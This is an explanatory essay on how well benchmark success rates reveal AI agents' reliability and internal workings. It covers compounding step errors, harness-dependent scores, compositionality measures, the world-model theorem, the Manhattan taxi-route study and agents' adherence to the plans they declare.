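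Recovery makes success on a long task more likely than the success rates of single attempts at each step would predict. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, with no retries, completes ten steps about 35% of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more try that is just as likely to work, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and completes all ten about 90% of the time.

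*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on scientific imaging problems, compares success on the complete program with separate checks of the plan and of the individual functions. When the plan and the functions were both correct, the complete program worked in only 5 of 7 cases. The other two failed because the pieces did not fit together; for instance, two files expected data in different shapes. When the plan and the functions were both wrong, the program still worked in 3 of 22 cases, because the agents noticed and corrected problems. A wrong plan lowered success from 45% to 14%, a larger drop than wrong functions caused, from 46% to 25%.

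### One model with two scores

A success rate depends on both the model and its harness, the software that runs the model and determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

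With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that both harnesses used the same model. Short tests of single steps require little memory, so two harnesses could give the same score on every part and very different scores on a long task. An evaluator who tests the parts with one harness therefore has little basis for predicting how the model will do on the long task with another.

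Scores from a single try per task also don't show how errors are distributed across tasks. GPT-5 always solves about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and never solves another third, but running each task once would show only a success rate of about 50%.

Suppose an agent succeeds on single steps 97% of the time on average and must carry out ten different ones. The product rule gives a 74% success rate for the whole chain. This could mean that every chain of ten steps works 74% of the time, or that 74% of chains always work and the rest never do. The average is the same, but a user who runs the same chain every day would see it fail about a quarter of the time in the first case, and either always or never in the second. Only repeated runs of the same chain can show which case applies.

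### Drawing conclusions from passed and failed parts

Even when the success rate of each part is known correctly, the success rate of the whole task can vary widely. Suppose an evaluator watches complete runs and finds that each of ten necessary steps succeeds in 95% of them. The agent completes the whole task in 95% of runs if the failures all fall in the same runs, but in only 50% if no two failures share a run. The product rule gives 60%, which lies between these limits. If the rates instead come from testing each step from a clean start, the true figure can fall outside the limits, because the steps may have different success rates within the task.

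Failure on one part when tested alone rules out success on the whole task only if every route goes through that part and the agent never finds the part easier in context. Højmark and colleagues showed that routes around a milestone are common even in tasks chosen for their fixed order. Context can also help, since an agent may find it easier to continue its own program than a golden solution that someone else wrote.

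Failure on the whole task is just as hard to trace to a part. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examines language-model agents on long security tasks, one of which was meant to test whether an agent can reuse something it obtained earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be bad at this, but checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed before obtaining what it was supposed to reuse. So although its success rate on the whole task accurately measured its reliability, that rate was nearly useless for judging its skill at reuse.

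Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance, and include tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. This takes little extra data. Zhao repeatedly divided 100 chains into halves and used each half at only one length. The test still detected that the shared steps were harder in the longer task in all 200 divisions of one set of chains, and in 76% of the divisions of another.

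## What success on combined tasks shows about an agent's internals

An agent that succeeds on new combinations of skills may contain reusable parts that it can join in any order, or many narrow routines that happen to cover the test. Unlike a list of routines, a description of reusable parts would also predict how the agent performs on combinations outside the test.

*Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, argues that success rates rarely show how an agent works internally, because the same success can fit several incompatible accounts of how it plans, calls tools, retrieves information, keeps track of the state or combines safety rules. The paper calls this "compositional underdetermination". It proposes that anyone who claims an agent is compositional should pair a behavioural test with a diagnostic of how the agent produced the behaviour, and it gives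 a minimum diagnostic for each of these abilities. Existing benchmarks could adopt this standard without new tasks.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on AI scientists, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known quantity for identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight attempts, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right, and that reasoning failed when conditions changed.

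### A blue cross moving left

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) collected both kinds of evidence in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*. They gave networks a picture of one coloured shape on a black canvas and a command to move it six pixels up or left. Two shapes, two colours and two moves make eight combinations, and training covered four of them: a red square moving up, a blue square moving up, a red cross moving up and a red square moving left. The hardest test was a blue cross moving left.

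A network that the researchers designed themselves got all of these pictures right, while three standard networks and one designed to recognise separate objects got none right. The researchers' network builds its answer by copying pixels from the input, and its last layer shows where each pixel came from. It rearranged whole rows and columns, background included, as its design required. It had not learned to find the shape and move it, since that would have left the background still. When the researchers trained the same design to rotate shapes, it failed the equivalent test.

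The perfect score therefore came largely from a built-in bias towards moving lines of pixels. I would still call this a reusable rule, since it works for either shape in either colour. But it differs from the rule "move the object", and the two would probably give different answers if the same rows contained another object that had to stay still. Every test picture had only one object, so both rules would have earned the same score.

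To say whether a network contains reusable parts, we need a definition of them. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose one based on compression. Let $Z$ be the network's internal activations for many inputs, and let $W$ describe each input's activations as a short sequence of symbols. $K(Z)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the activations, and $K(Z \mid W)$ is the length of the part that is still needed once $W$ is known. The compositionality of the activations is

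$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

Suppose the shortest program has 10,000 bits. If 9,000 of them list the parts in each scene and 1,000 give the rule that turns parts into activations, $C$ is 10. If the network stores almost every combination separately, the rule is a long table. With 9,000 bits for the table and 1,000 for the parts, $C$ is 1.1. Researchers can estimate these lengths but can't compute them exactly. By this definition, compositionality is a matter of degree and depends on the activations, so two agents that behave identically can be compositional to different degrees.

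### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in *General agents contain world models* that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It implies that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

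The theorem uses composite goals. The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and a composite goal is a set of one or more such lists, any of which the agent can complete. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the two rooms in the opposite order before returning. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list, which is three for this robot.

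The agent must also satisfy a regret condition, which compares it with the best possible agent. For every composite goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1 - \delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent achieves } \psi)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest tolerated shortfall. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The condition allows for goals that are hard for everyone, but it allows no exceptions among the goals.

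### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose the kitchen robot always manages to grasp the cup, and 70% of its grasps are by the side. An observer who doesn't know this figure could find it as follows:

1. Ask the robot to grasp the cup ten times, putting it back after each grasp, and to achieve one of two results: at most $r$ side grips, or more than $r$. The robot's first action must commit it to one of the two.
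2. Repeat the request for each value of $r$ and record the choice.
3. Find the value of $r$ at which the choice switches.

When $r$ is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance of success, so an optimal robot chooses it. When $r$ is 7, "at most seven" is the better choice, with a 62% chance. A switch at this point implies that the true probability of a successful grasp is between about 65% and 74%. With a hundred grasps instead of ten, the range would narrow to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each request, not any grasps.

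An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Goals a hundred times as deep therefore make the bound ten times as tight. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 1,001 must still encode this probability to within 0.065.

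Rare events are an exception. If grasping cracks the cup once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability of a crack, so the agent could be wrong about the risk and still satisfy the condition.

The bound guarantees nothing at depth one. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Such an agent can choose the best action without encoding how likely that action is to work.

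### A transition table is not a short symbolic model

The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change and where the agent can reach any state from any other. This rules out irreversible damage, such as a cracked cup that nobody can replace. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, although the version for randomised agents requires $\delta$ to be below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternative lists are enough, whereas in the original proof a request about ten grasps joins 1,024 lists, one for every possible sequence of results.

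The regret condition is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because a single goal at which the agent always fails violates it. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violate it, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a similar procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that assumes a limit only on the average regret over a set of test goals. But the observer must still be able to give the agent strange goals, such as using at most six side grips in ten grasps.

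The procedure recovers a table of probabilities. For the small test environment, this table has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries. A world described by ten predicates can have up to 1,024 states, so its table could need about a million entries for each action. An action model would be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't imply that an accurate one exists, and it doesn't provide the predicates needed to write one.

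The table also describes single actions, which for a neural robot are small movements of the arm. To find out what happens when the robot tries to grasp a cup, someone would have to simulate its policy in the recovered model from many starting states, then look for symbols that summarise the results.

The theorem also doesn't show how the agent works. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A huge lookup table listing the best action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the condition, and the observer could recover the same probabilities from it as from an agent that plans. Like PCML, the procedure uses only behaviour, but it describes the environment rather than the agent's responses to requests.

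### Taxi routes without a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an example of a model that performs well without a coherent world model. They computed shortest routes for taxi trips in Manhattan, wrote them as compass directions and trained a transformer to predict the next turn. For new trips, 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible.

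Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route, along with the results for a model trained on random walks through the city:

| Training routes | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
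| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The random-walk model was larger and had about 30 times as many training routes. But size and quantity probably do not explain its advantage, because the success rate of another model of the same size, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, also fell sharply, to 3% with detours at 10% of turns. Random walks visit parts of the map that efficient routes never reach, including the places detours lead to.

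Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the taxi models' predictions depend only on the current state, as an action model's do. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The test counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such thresholds as sensitive. The random-walk model's low score may therefore exaggerate its practical faults, since the model coped well with detours.

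Checking only whether the predicted next turns were legal would have missed the problem, since nearly 100% of each model's were. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can score about this high while ignoring the state of the game. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, and a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

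In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns most readily from a little new data. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When they looked for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they found a different, meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

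A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. This may be somewhat unfair, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, and almost nothing about a light planet's mass can be inferred from its orbit. The paper's results for the board game Othello avoid this problem, since the moves fully determine the board. A model trained on Othello moves and then made to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal next moves, so it had learned about as much of the state as its original task required.

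### Whether the theorem and the underdetermination argument conflict

I don't think the theorem and the underdetermination argument conflict. The theorem concerns how much information about the environment an agent's behaviour contains, while the argument concerns the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A giant lookup table and a planner with reusable parts could both satisfy the regret condition, and both would then encode nearly the same transition probabilities. They could still differ greatly in compositionality, in Elmoznino and colleagues' sense.

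The theorem shows that an agent competent at all deep goals cannot be relying on a few shortcuts that ignore how the environment works. But a high benchmark score is much weaker evidence than the theorem requires. Reaching a destination is a goal of depth one, however many turns the trip takes, so the theorem does not guarantee that the taxi model contains a street map. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent fails the regret condition in the real environment, the same policy satisfies it in some other environment. Observing the policy is then not enough to identify the true transition probabilities.

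Models that learned to compose string functions by reinforcement learning also showed transfer to number puzzles. This transfer is better evidence of a reusable procedure than their scores on string functions alone, but it doesn't show what the procedure is.

### Plans that agents declare and then abandon

Language models seem to offer an easier way to learn how they work, because they can write out a plan before they act. If agents followed these plans, an observer could use them to predict behaviour without an action model. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this in September 2026. Each agent wrote a plan and then acted step by step with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between:

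| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The WebArena row is uncertain because the paper's text gives a range of 65.6% to 69.1% instead. On the other three benchmarks, the agents abandoned or reordered most of their plans.

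On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. If its chance of following each step didn't depend on the plan's length, the product rule would predict at least 29% for the longer plans.

The exact percentages depend on a rough measure. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement was 0.35 with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 with the program. Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is evidently hard, but a drop from 49.6% to 4.8% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

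An agent can be right to leave its plan because of what it finds, but plan quality was also a poor predictor of success. DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 when a language model rated their quality, yet the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.19 for either model tested.

Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that force an agent to keep to its plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 56% with a fixed plan and to 63% when the agent could revise the remaining steps. It reached 92% when the agent tried several plans and a judge picked the best result, but much of that gain may come from the extra attempts. Enforcing a fixed plan made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the success rate was 37% with enforcement, 36% with the plan only in the prompt, and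 38% with no plan.

Enforcing a plan makes it a reliable guide to what the agent will try, but predicting whether the steps will achieve the goal still requires a model of their effects. The ALFWorld agent that could revise its plan completed every step it declared in every task, yet it still failed 37% of the tasks.
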